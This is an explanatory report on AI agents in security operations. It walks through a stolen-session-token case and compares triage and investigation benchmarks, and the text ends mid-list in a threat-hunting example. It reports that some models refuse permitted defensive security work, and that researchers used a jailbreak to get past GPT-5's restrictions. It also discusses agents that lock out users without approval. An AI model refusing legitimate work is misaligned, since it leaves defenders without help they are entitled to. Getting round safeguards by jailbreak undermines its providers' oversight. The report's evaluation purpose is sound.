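# AI in threat hunting, detection engineering and incident response: evidence, tool limits and audit trails

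## How security teams find and handle attacks, and where AI enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. ISACA's article *How to Build a Great SOC* gives CompTIA's definition, a team of experts who monitor an organisation's environment, and Microsoft's, which also includes preventing attacks. Analysts decide which alerts show a real attack (alert triage), search for intruders that no alert has revealed (threat hunting), write and maintain the rules that raise alerts (detection engineering), and investigate, stop and clean up after attacks (incident response). Since about 2023, security companies and researchers have applied large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text and code, to all of this work.

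Security teams work from telemetry, the records that computers, networks, accounts and cloud services produce about their own activity. Much of it flows into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores the records and lets analysts search them and run detection rules. Laptops and servers usually also run endpoint detection and response software, which logs the programs that start on a machine and the connections they open. Analysts can also use it to cut the machine off from the network.

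### A stolen session token

In an invented example, a clerk in a company's finance department searches for "Office 365" and clicks the first result, which is an advertisement. The page it opens looks and behaves like Microsoft's login page because an attacker's server relays everything she types to the real page and sends the real responses back. She enters her password and approves the prompt on her phone. Microsoft's servers then issue a session token, a piece of data that her browser will send with every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again, and the attacker's server keeps a copy of it.

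An attacker needs only a copy of a session cookie to get past some forms of multi-factor login, because the session has already passed the check. The cookie often stays valid for a long time. The technique has its own entry, *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), in ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

*Investigating Storm-2755*, by Microsoft's incident responders, describes a real group that used this kind of search result to catch Canadian employees and tried to redirect their salaries. One employee's pay went to the attackers' account. IT Brief New Zealand reported that email fraud made up 45% of the incidents that the security company LevelBlue examined from April to June 2026, and that attackers had got past multi-factor login in every email fraud case where the victim used it. LevelBlue sees only organisations where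 something has already gone wrong, so its figures don't show how often multi-factor login works.

### From telemetry to an alert

In the invented case, the sign-in log shows a successful login to the clerk's account at 09:01, with an IP address and a session ID. At 09:03, the log of Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read mail and files in Microsoft's cloud, shows a request with the same session ID from a different IP address. Neither record is alarming on its own. In the Storm-2755 cases, Microsoft similarly found that the session ID stayed the same while the user agent, the label a browser or program uses to identify itself, changed to that of Axios, a common programming library.

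A detection rule is a stored query that looks for such combinations. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, publishes one for this case, called *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access*. Every five minutes, it searches the last hour of both logs and groups the records by session ID and five-minute slot. If a group contains a sign-in, a Graph request no earlier than the sign-in, and more than one IP address, the rule raises a high-severity alert. The clerk's two records fall in the same slot, 09:00 to 09:05, so they trigger the alert.

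The detection could easily have failed, because the time slots are fixed to the clock. A sign-in at 09:04 and a Graph request at 09:06 would fall in different slots and raise no alert. An attacker who waited an hour after the login would also escape detection. A detection engineer can widen the window, but the rule will then flag more people who have only switched on a VPN or left the office with a phone, both of which Elastic lists as harmless causes. MITRE's *Detect Use of Stolen Web Session Cookies Across Platforms* (2025) leaves several such settings for each organisation to choose, including how far back to look for a genuine login and how much a browser's fingerprint may change before it counts as a different browser.

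Elastic wrote its rule in the query language of its product. Sigma is an open format for detection rules that software can translate into the query languages of different SIEMs. SigmaHQ, the project behind the main public collection, offers more than 3,000 Sigma rules. Some are very short. *Anomalous Token* (Morowczynski, 2023), a rule for token theft, has a log source (the risk detections of Microsoft's cloud), a single condition (the detection type is "anomalousToken"), a severity and a note on false positives. Microsoft's algorithms do nearly all the detecting, and the rule reports their result. The rule also has an ATT&CK technique number, and a team can use such tags to check which techniques its rules cover.

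### Triage and investigation

An analyst opens the alert at 09:20 and has to decide whether two lines in a log amount to an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves a computing asset, and an adverse event as an event with a negative consequence. A cybersecurity incident is a narrower category, limited to occurrences that actually or imminently endanger information or systems without lawful authority, or that break the law or security policy.

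Elastic suggests first checking whether both addresses fit the user and the region, whether an unfamiliar application has appeared in the session, and whether anyone has recently reported phishing. Microsoft's *Alert grading for session cookie theft alert* adds a further step, tracing the stolen session ID through the cloud logs to see what its holder did, which usually settles the matter. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook* warns that some token alerts have no matching entry in the sign-in log, so an analyst who checks only that log may find nothing and close the case.

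The second address belongs to a hosting company in a country where the firm has no staff. Someone using the same session ID searched the intranet for "payroll" at 09:10. At 09:14 a new inbox rule began moving every message containing the word "bank" to a folder the clerk never opens, and at 09:18 someone sent the personnel department a question about direct deposit. Storm-2755 has done all of this, with the same subject line. The analyst telephones the clerk, since the attacker can read her email, and she confirms that none of the activity was hers. Microsoft advises teams to assume a breach if they cannot confirm that activity is valid, so the conclusion would have been the same if nobody had been able to reach her.

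### How a hunter could have found the intruder

Suppose the login had come at 09:04 and no alert had appeared. A threat hunter starts from a suspicion, such as that someone is replaying stolen tokens to access finance staff's accounts, and searches for evidence of it. Microsoft's public repository for its Sentinel SIEM includes a query called *Anomalous non-interactive token issuance after interactive sign-in (AiTM pattern)*, which finds background sign-ins from a different address and a different network within ten minutes of the user's own login. Microsoft also published a query that finds new inbox rules that hide messages about banks or direct deposits. Its responders saw the stolen sessions renew about every 30 minutes until someone revoked the tokens, so a hunter can also look for renewals at that interval.

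Such queries return too many results to serve as alarms, so SigmaHQ keeps hunting rules separate from detection rules and describes the hunting rules as broader starting points for an analyst.

The case for hunting rests on how long intruders go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, the Google-owned response firm where Kutscher is a vice president. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers using false identities. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample, and the median leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet. Kutscher also notes that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90, so neither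 people nor AI tools can search the older records.

### Containment and recovery

Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading. For the clerk's account, the responders revoke her sessions, reset her password, block the attacker's address and remove the inbox rule. They also check whether the attacker has registered a new phone or device for multi-factor login, and warn the personnel department.

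After responders revoke a session, an attacker may keep access until the current access token expires. *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that many tokens are self-contained. The server keeps no list of them, so nobody can cancel one. Instead, responders can often cancel the refresh token, which a browser uses to get new access tokens.

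Containment also does harm when the verdict is wrong, and sometimes when it is right. CISA warns that reissuing tokens may disrupt legitimate sessions. Microsoft tells responders to weigh the business effect before they disable an account, and adds that learning more about the attacker is sometimes more useful than acting at once. If the clerk runs the monthly wages and today is payday, locking her out could do more damage than the intruder has done so far. A person who knows the company will realize this, but an AI model can take it into account only if it has been given the relevant information.

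In NIST's current vocabulary, the alert and triage fall under Detect, containment under Respond, and the return of the clerk's account to normal use under Recover. Three other functions, Govern, Identify and Protect, cover preparation. Nelson and colleagues contrast this with the 2012 edition, which depicted incident response as a cycle of tasks for a separate team. Incidents were rare then, and most were over within a day or two. Today recovery often takes weeks or months, and they want lessons shared as soon as they are learned. In the clerk's case, the detection engineer can fix the gap between the five-minute slots before the final report is finished.

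### The same case with an agent

A security team can give an alert to a language model, which on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools repeatedly, with each result shaping the next step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) splits the cycle into eight stages, from perceiving the task to reflecting on the result, and notes that simple agents skip planning and reflection.

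In a simplified version of the loop for the clerk's alert, the program first gives the model the alert and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "search the sign-in log for this session ID over the last 24 hours". The program runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The result contains two IP addresses, and the model requests the owner of the second, which is a hosting company. It then requests the mailbox changes made under the session, and the results show the inbox rule. After a handful of these rounds, the model returns a conclusion instead of another tool call.

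In this loop, other software carries out each of the model's calls and can block any of them, so the model never acts on a system directly. The results include text the attacker wrote, such as the message to the personnel department, and the model receives this text through the same channel as its instructions.

The agent may have four roles in a case. In the most limited, *summarising*, the model writes a paragraph for the analyst about records that software has already gathered. A bad summary can mislead, but the analyst can check it against the records beside it.

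An agent that is *investigating with read-only tools* chooses which logs to search. These tools don't let it lock anyone out, but it can still do harm by looking in the wrong place. If it searches only the sign-in log, finds nothing and marks the alert as a harmless VPN connection, the analyst may never open the alert, and the attacker stays in the mailbox.

*Proposing an action* means the agent drafts an order, such as "revoke all sessions for this account and delete this inbox rule", and an authorised person approves or rejects it. The amount of protection this gives depends on whether that person has the time and evidence to disagree.

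When *taking an action*, the agent sends the order itself. It may do so at 09:06, before the attacker has found the payroll page. The analyst in the story didn't open the alert until 09:20. If the alert is a false alarm, the agent locks out the clerk just as quickly.

Shahriar and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy for AI systems. At Level 0 the system only makes recommendations, at Level 1 it assists a person as a copilot, at Level 2 it acts as an agent but needs approval at critical points, and at Level 3 it works from end to end with little or no human intervention. They stress that the levels measure authority, not ability, so the same model can be used at any of them. Across the 274 papers in their survey, agents built for defence had less autonomy than agents built for attack, because the defensive ones often had to wait for human approval. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*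 (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels and rates the security risk higher at each. Both scales fit some security work awkwardly, such as an agent that runs forty log searches unsupervised but can only recommend what to do next. For a SOC, whether an agent can change a system or only read it matters more than how many steps it takes between approvals.

### Agents and playbooks

Security tools acted without human approval before security teams used language models. Antivirus programs were quarantining files in the 1990s, and intrusion prevention systems were dropping suspicious network traffic in the 2000s. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, reports that virtually every mature SOC has automation for collecting, enriching and analysing data. Many teams also run automated playbooks, programs that carry out a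 fixed series of steps when a certain alert appears.

Entra Diff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), a page that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, includes a policy that covers the clerk's case almost exactly. It applies to users who log in without a password. When the risk detections flag an anomalous token, the system revokes the user's sessions and prompts for a new login. If Microsoft's threat intelligence shows that an attacker has added a device, the system disables the device. A fixed policy determines the response, even if the algorithms that detect the risk are elaborate.

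People write every branch of a playbook beforehand, so a tester can check each one, while an agent chooses its steps as it works. According to Lazer and colleagues, this lets an agent widen its search to related users and machines when the first finding warrants it, whereas classical monitoring checks predefined data against fixed thresholds. An agent could follow the clerk's session to an inbox rule that no playbook author had thought of. However, nobody can list its possible paths in advance, and it may take different paths for the same alert on different days.

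Critics of autonomous agents therefore need to show more than that an automatic lockout may hit an innocent user. The policy above carries the same risk, and organisations accept it because they know when the lockout will happen and what it will do. A mixed design keeps part of that predictability. The agent investigates freely and decides whether to revoke the clerk's sessions, but it can only act by starting a playbook whose steps people have written and tested.

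Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or auditable behaviour.

### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Three measures recur in the research. Recall is the share of real attacks that the analyst or tool catches. Precision is the share of its escalations that turn out to be real attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly escalates. The last two sound alike and can differ enormously, because precision depends on how rare attacks are. An invented tool with the same abilities in two settings makes the point:

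| | Monthly alerts of a SOC | Benchmark, half of it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 100 | 500 |
| Attacks caught | 90 | 450 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 495 | 25 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |

An analyst who bought the tool because of its 95% figure would find that more than five in six of its escalations were false alarms, even though the tool had not changed.

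People who build detections trade these measures off against each other. Microsoft states that it historically tuned its "anomalous token" detection to be noisier than others, and that even after improvements the low- and medium-risk results contain more false positives than usual. It describes another detection, which flags logins that pass through a malicious relay like the one in the clerk's case, as high in precision. Noise is tolerable when a detection only prompts an analyst to look, but when an agent or a policy uses it to lock accounts, each false positive stops an employee from working.

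### What each kind of evidence can show

In a benchmark, an agent would receive the clerk's logs and be scored on whether its verdict matched the known answer. Anyone can repeat the test and compare models on the same questions. But the benchmark's designers choose the mix of attacks and harmless activity, the answers may have leaked into a model's training data, and the recorded attacker never reacts to what the agent does. A score also applies only to the model tested, and a result from 2024 is a weak guide to the models of late 2026. Nie and colleagues add that success at the final task doesn't show whether the agent used the evidence faithfully or stayed within its permissions. For example, an agent that calls every foreign login an attack would get the clerk's case right.

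In a simulation, the agent can act and the attacker can respond. If the agent revokes the clerk's session, the simulated intruder may switch to a second stolen account, and the researchers can calculate the harm caused by the lockout. However, the simulation's designers chose the values used to calculate that harm, as well as the size of the network and the attacker's habits.

Experiments with people test whether analysts work better with the tool than without it. If researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the AI caused it. But the tasks tend to be short, and analysts who know researchers are timing them may check an AI's summary more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

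Field data come from real alerts in their real proportions, often in numbers no experiment can match. Their main weakness is that they can't establish recall, because nobody knows how many attacks both the analysts and the tool missed. When "correct" means the AI agreed with the analyst, their shared mistakes count as successes. Teams that adopt a tool early may also differ from those that wait. The company that sells the tool often owns the data and decides what to publish.

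A case report follows one real incident in detail. It can show that something is possible, such as an agent tracing a stolen session in minutes or locking out the wrong person, and it can reveal a failure that no benchmark was designed to test. It can't show how often such events happen, since incidents are usually published because they were unusual. Its author is also often the victim or a supplier with a reputation to protect.

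## Benchmark tests of alert triage and incident investigation

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark from October 2026. In each test, an agent starts with one alert, searches a live SIEM for more information, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. The paper compares five common ways of organising an agent's work. With each of the five, agents dismissed at least 40% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. Kantchelian works for Google, which sells security software, and the other three researchers are at Virginia Tech and North Carolina State University.

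### A single alert and a searchable log

The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts on both attacks and routine activity. The logs came with a label for each attack event, and an alert counts as attack-related if it matches one of these labels. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 (18%) were attack-related. The agent can't see the labels, but it can fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts, and look for spikes and rare combinations.

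All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In Direct-Prompt, the model makes up to three tool calls and gives its verdict in a single pass. ReAct uses the same loop as the agent in the clerk's case, with up to five tool calls. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own verdict. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions to check its verdict before revising it.

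The researchers compare the approaches by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Direct-Prompt, the cheapest approach, had the highest F1 score, 0.744. Nearly everything it escalated was a real attack, but it caught only 134 of the 225 attack alerts. The other four approaches scored between 0.371 and 0.625. Chain-of-Verification scored lowest and missed 70% of the attack alerts, although it used more than six times as many tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) as Direct-Prompt.

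The benchmark's software kept every query and result, so the researchers could trace where the investigations went wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents tended to close the alert anyway. This tendency is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. The pattern doesn't prove that empty results caused the misses, since an attack that leaves few traces may be hard to recognise however the agent searches.

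Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had.

Four of the five approaches also searched more fully before escalating an alert than before dismissing one. ReAct, for example, averaged 1.24 searches that returned records before an escalation and 0.92 before a dismissal. Dismissals ought to rest on the fuller search, since perhaps nobody will reopen a dismissed alert.

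### Dividing the work among several agents

Tsegai and colleagues designed a remedy called AIDA, which splits each investigation into four roles. A Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence. An Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. An Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge decides the case or sends it back for another round. Its instructions allow it to dismiss an alert only with a positive explanation or after a sufficiently complete search.

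One harmless alert in the test reported a successful mail login. The Strategist found seven logins to the account from one internal address within three minutes, attributed them to a script, and declared an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary replied that the log contained no failed login and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge dismissed the alert.

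AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 on the same 1,247 alerts with the same model. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones.

The debate between the agents accounts for less of this result than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist on only 31 alerts, all harmless ones that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The debate therefore cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught no additional attacks. The Strategist's initial decisions already had a recall of 97%, compared with 60% under Direct-Prompt.

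The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the rise. They tell the model that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that a lack of related events is not evidence that an alert is benign, and that the alert text may be the only sign of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test the five simpler approaches with these instructions, so a better prompt alone might have closed most of the gap. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone scored 0.917 using 6,737 tokens per alert, and the full system scored 0.952 using 36,988. That difference was not statistically significant, but removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide caused a significant drop, to 0.895.

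The test mostly measures whether an agent recognises someone scanning a web server, because two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have scored about 0.99 without a language model. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network the same rules might fire on a badly written web program. Only two alerts concerned an intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them.

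The researchers also ran AIDA on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. This result is better evidence that the design works beyond web scans, although both recordings come from the same collection.

A year earlier, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) described a system with a similar division of labour, from George Mason University and the security vendor Fluency Security. The system was tested on investigations from real SOCs. One agent matches the alert to a workflow, such as "impossible travel" between two logins. Other agents look up the user, the machine and recent activity, and a final agent writes the verdict. If any workflow calls for escalation, the whole alert goes to an analyst.

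On alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they calculate it on alerts that the system marked as needing no action, so it is not the share of harmless alerts wrongly escalated and is not comparable with the rates in other studies. Wei and colleagues don't give the size of the test set.

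People wrote the decision rules inside each CORTEX workflow, and some are debatable. The workflow for commands run in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, escalates malicious code only if the user is an administrator. If an attacker ran such code from an ordinary user's account, the workflow would mark the alert as needing no action. A high score could mean that the agents investigate well together or that they apply the vendor's rules faithfully, and the comparison with a single agent doesn't separate these explanations.

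### Investigations beyond a yes or no

After a triage verdict, someone still has to find out what the attacker did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this work with SIABench, a benchmark that appeared in March 2026. The researchers, from Concordia University and the Canadian defence department's research agency, took 25 incidents and 229 questions from training platforms for junior analysts. The agent gets evidence files, such as a recording of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and runs forensic tools on them from a command line.

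The original questions often contained part of the answer. For example, an agent asked "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" learns that there was a port scan, which is a search for open network ports on a machine. The researchers changed the question to ask first whether the traffic contains evidence of a scan. The new wording still hints at what to look for, and an investigator would not get that hint in a real incident.

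Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of 11 models, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in five. Some questions depend on earlier ones, so a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer any of the later questions about that PDF. This dependence was the most common reason for failure in both models.

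Solutions to the training exercises are on the web, so the models could have memorised some of them. To check, Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, which is close to its benchmark score. This suggests that memorisation contributed little to that score, but 20 questions are too few to be sure.

ExCyTIn-Bench, which Wu, Velazco and colleagues presented in 2026, also consists of questions about attacks, but the agent has to find the evidence by querying a database of logs from Microsoft's cloud services and following links from one record to the next. In the clerk's case, a comparable question would be which mailbox rule someone created from the second address. The benchmark is a fair test of tracing an intruder, but it provides little evidence about how well an agent recognizes false alarms, because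 the agent only answers questions about incidents and never has to decide whether an alert deserves attention.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) includes much more harmless activity. Its benchmark, AuditBench, comes from the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google. It has 51 scenarios built from detailed Windows and Linux records of programs, files and connections. The model reads the records in chunks of 400 lines and can't search them. It judges each chunk either to decide whether an alert is real or to find one kind of activity, such as data theft or movement to another machine.

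The five models tested, all from 2025, raised far too many false alarms. In the alert task on a large public recording, every model caught all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks, and even GPT-5 flagged 12. Perfect recall is easy to achieve in this task because flagging one chunk anywhere in an attack scenario counts as a catch. A model that flagged everything would also have a recall of 100%.

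GPT-5's 8% error rate per chunk understates the risk of a false alarm over a whole scenario, because harmless scenarios in this recording averaged 14 or 15 chunks. If the errors fell at random, about 70% of these scenarios would have at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but an analyst who feeds a model an hour of logs in pieces still gives it many chances to be wrong.

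Many false alarms came from the names of files, programs or tasks. One uncompromised computer had a scheduled task called "clear_logs", and several models took the name as a sign that an intruder was erasing evidence. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models raised and found that 18 relied heavily on such names. They concede that four of the 19 involved activity that some security teams would want to investigate anyway, such as switching off a system integrity check.

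Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several models could filter them out. The result depends heavily on how a team combines them. In ALERT-BENCH, the five approaches together caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, far more than any one caught alone. But a team that escalated every alert flagged by any approach would also have escalated 143 harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts that all five flagged would have removed nearly all the false alarms but caught only 32 of the attack alerts.

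Models improve quickly, and a newer one may not need the same help. On SIABench, GPT-4o answered an average of 57.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 80.7%. Telling the model to reason before each action clearly helped GPT-4o but made no significant difference to GPT-5. The failures in ALERT-BENCH were from GPT-4.1, which was about 18 months old when the benchmark appeared. Tsegai and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of the five approaches with a newer model.

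AIDA also ran with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, matched GPT-4.1's score of 0.952 on the 300-alert subset. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times as large, scored 0.717, and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.098. Qwen's result is good news for organisations that don't want to send their logs to an outside provider, but they would have to test their chosen model first.

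### Tests with few alerts

SIABench also tests triage, using two sets of alerts. One has 100 alerts, half of them real, and the other has 35, five of them real. Each alert comes with a recording of the network traffic around it, so the agent doesn't have to decide where to look. GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the larger set and 97.1% of the smaller set.

In the smaller set, each of the four models tested caught four of the five attacks, even though GPT-4o-mini was clearly the weakest and wrongly escalated 16 of the 30 harmless alerts. Five attacks are too few to tell a good model from a poor one, because catching four of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

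In their January 2026 survey, Lazer and colleagues scored a prototype on only six alerts. A test this small can show that the prototype's parts work together, but not how often its verdicts are correct. An agent that is right 70% of the time would get all six right in about 12% of such tests, and even a perfect score would have a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 54% accuracy. Each alert changes the score by 17 percentage points.

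GPT-5's most impressive result in SIABench, correctly dismissing all 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, has the same weakness. An agent with a 2% false positive rate would do this by luck about one time in five, and that rate would produce many false positives in a busy SOC.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real, and its agent has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. The agent escalates 19 of the 20 real alerts and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive about 219 alerts, of which 19 are real, so precision is about 9%.

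If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the base rate, meaning the share of all alerts that are real, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of alerts that are real and escalated. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and escalated. In the example, p is 0.002, so the fraction is 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.01996), or about 0.09.

In a balanced test set p is one half, so p and 1 − p cancel out and precision becomes r / (r + f). The same agent then has a precision of 98%, because the set contains only one harmless alert it could misclassify for every attack, compared with 499 in the SOC. A test set with any mix of alerts can give sound estimates of r and f, but its precision, F1 and accuracy apply only to that mix.

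The rates measured in the benchmarks can be applied to the example SOC with the formula. The table assumes that the rates stay the same there, which is optimistic because a new network brings new kinds of harmless activity. The SIABench rows use that benchmark's larger set.

| Agent and benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision with 20 real alerts in 10,000 | False alarms a day |
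|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, ALERT-BENCH | 60% | 0.1% | 99% | 55% | 10 |
| AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | 14% | 117 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SIABench | 100% | 8% | 93% | 2% | 798 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SIABench | 86% | 36% | 70% | 0.5% | 3,593 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and AIDA have nearly the same precision in their tests, but in the SOC one would raise almost seven times as many false alarms as the other. Direct-Prompt's low false-alarm rate makes it look attractive, but it would miss about eight real alerts a day. That rate is also based on a single false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts, so one more or one fewer would change its precision in the table considerably.

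An agent would need a false positive rate of about 0.19% to reach 50% precision in this SOC at the same recall. Researchers would need to test it on about 1,500 harmless alerts to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2%, even if it made no mistakes.

A precision of 9% can still be useful. The agent cuts the number of alerts an analyst has to read from 10,000 to 219, and raises the share that are real from one in 500 to about one in 12. But it also closes one real alert each day. How much this matters depends on whether other alerts reveal the same intruder. One intrusion can set off many alerts. All 225 in ALERT-BENCH belong to one multi-stage attack, and an agent that missed 40% of them would probably still have detected it. If the missed alert is the only trace of a stolen session, as it was for the clerk, nobody will notice the theft until her salary goes missing, unless a threat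 hunter happens to search without an alert.

### The price of an investigation

With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert and Direct-Prompt 1.6 cents, or about $1,090 and $160 a day for a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts daily. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for a single agent with tools, so the same SOC would need about 18 copies of CORTEX running around the clock to keep up.

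Longer investigations cost more, and *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) measures that cost. It tests an agent on a public competition from Splunk, a SIEM vendor. The competition has 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, worth 10,300 points in total, and a wrong answer reveals a hint that lowers the score. The agent could search the logs for free, but a web search cost half a cent and a full record of a domain's past owners cost $1.29. The researchers capped spending at $2.10 for each attempt at a question.

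| Model | Share of points | Cost per 1,000 points | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $4.70 | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 309 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 81.4% | $7.70 | 1,580 |

The best model also cost the least per point, because it found the right records with few searches. When the researchers doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap to $4.20, it made about 500 more tool calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This agrees with ALERT-BENCH, where the approaches that used more tokens than Direct-Prompt did worse. Extra spending helped far more on attack tasks. In a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10.

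The scores probably overstate how well the agent can investigate. Splunk's data have been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at the logs. For 23 of the questions, the agent also received findings from earlier in the case that a real investigator would have had to work out.

Some models also refuse defensive work, because providers train them or add filters to block hacking. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts at the Splunk questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 in two. Jajodia and colleagues resorted to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to get GPT-5 through SIABench. A SOC can hardly rely on a jailbreak during an incident, so it should count refusals when it compares models.

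None of these prices includes the analyst's time. If each of the 200 daily false alarms in the example took 15 minutes to check, analysts would spend 50 hours a day on them, or more than six full shifts. At almost any plausible wage, those hours cost more than AIDA's $1,090, so a SOC could save money with a more expensive agent if it raised noticeably fewer false alarms. Trials with human analysts can show how long such a check takes.

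## Benchmark tests of threat hunting

A threat hunter starts with a suspicion, rather than the alert or question an agent is given in the triage benchmarks, and there may be no attacker to find. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five AI models on a database of raw Windows logs without hints, and the best model found an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. Agents do much better in tests that give them a lead, such as the name of an affected account, although those tests also differ in other ways.

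In their survey, Nie and colleagues describe one hunting system as one of the few defensive agents that proactively look for threats.

### Why a hunt is hard to automate and to score

Without an alert, a hunter doesn't know which account or machine to look at, or when, and has to choose the kind of attack, the log and the period to search. Almost every record is harmless. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark on intruders who try to stay hidden for a long time, gives the proportion of attack records in each of its scenarios. In the scenario named after the attacker group UAT4356, about 21 of the roughly 409,500 log records from 75 hours (0.0051%) belong to the attack. Someone who read 1,000 records at random would have a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

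Hunting is also harder to score than triage. A triage verdict is right or wrong, but the designer of a hunting test has to decide what counts as a find. One command by an intruder can leave many log records, and a hunter needs only one of them to open an investigation. A benchmark that counts records will give a very low score to a hunter who reports only one.

Even the time of an attack can be uncertain. While preparing a public recording for AuditBench, Anand and colleagues found that the documented times of malicious actions often differed by seconds from those in the logs, so they had to search for the matching records themselves.

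### One hunt, step by step

Suppose the clerk from the earlier example logged in at 09:04, so the attacker's first request fell in the next five-minute slot and no alert appeared. An agent could find the intruder as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. **Hypothesis.** Someone is replaying session tokens stolen from finance staff. If so, the sign-in log should show background sign-ins from an unfamiliar network shortly after an employee's own login.
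2. **Query.** The agent searches the last 30 days of sign-ins by the 40 people in finance for a second network within ten minutes of a login.
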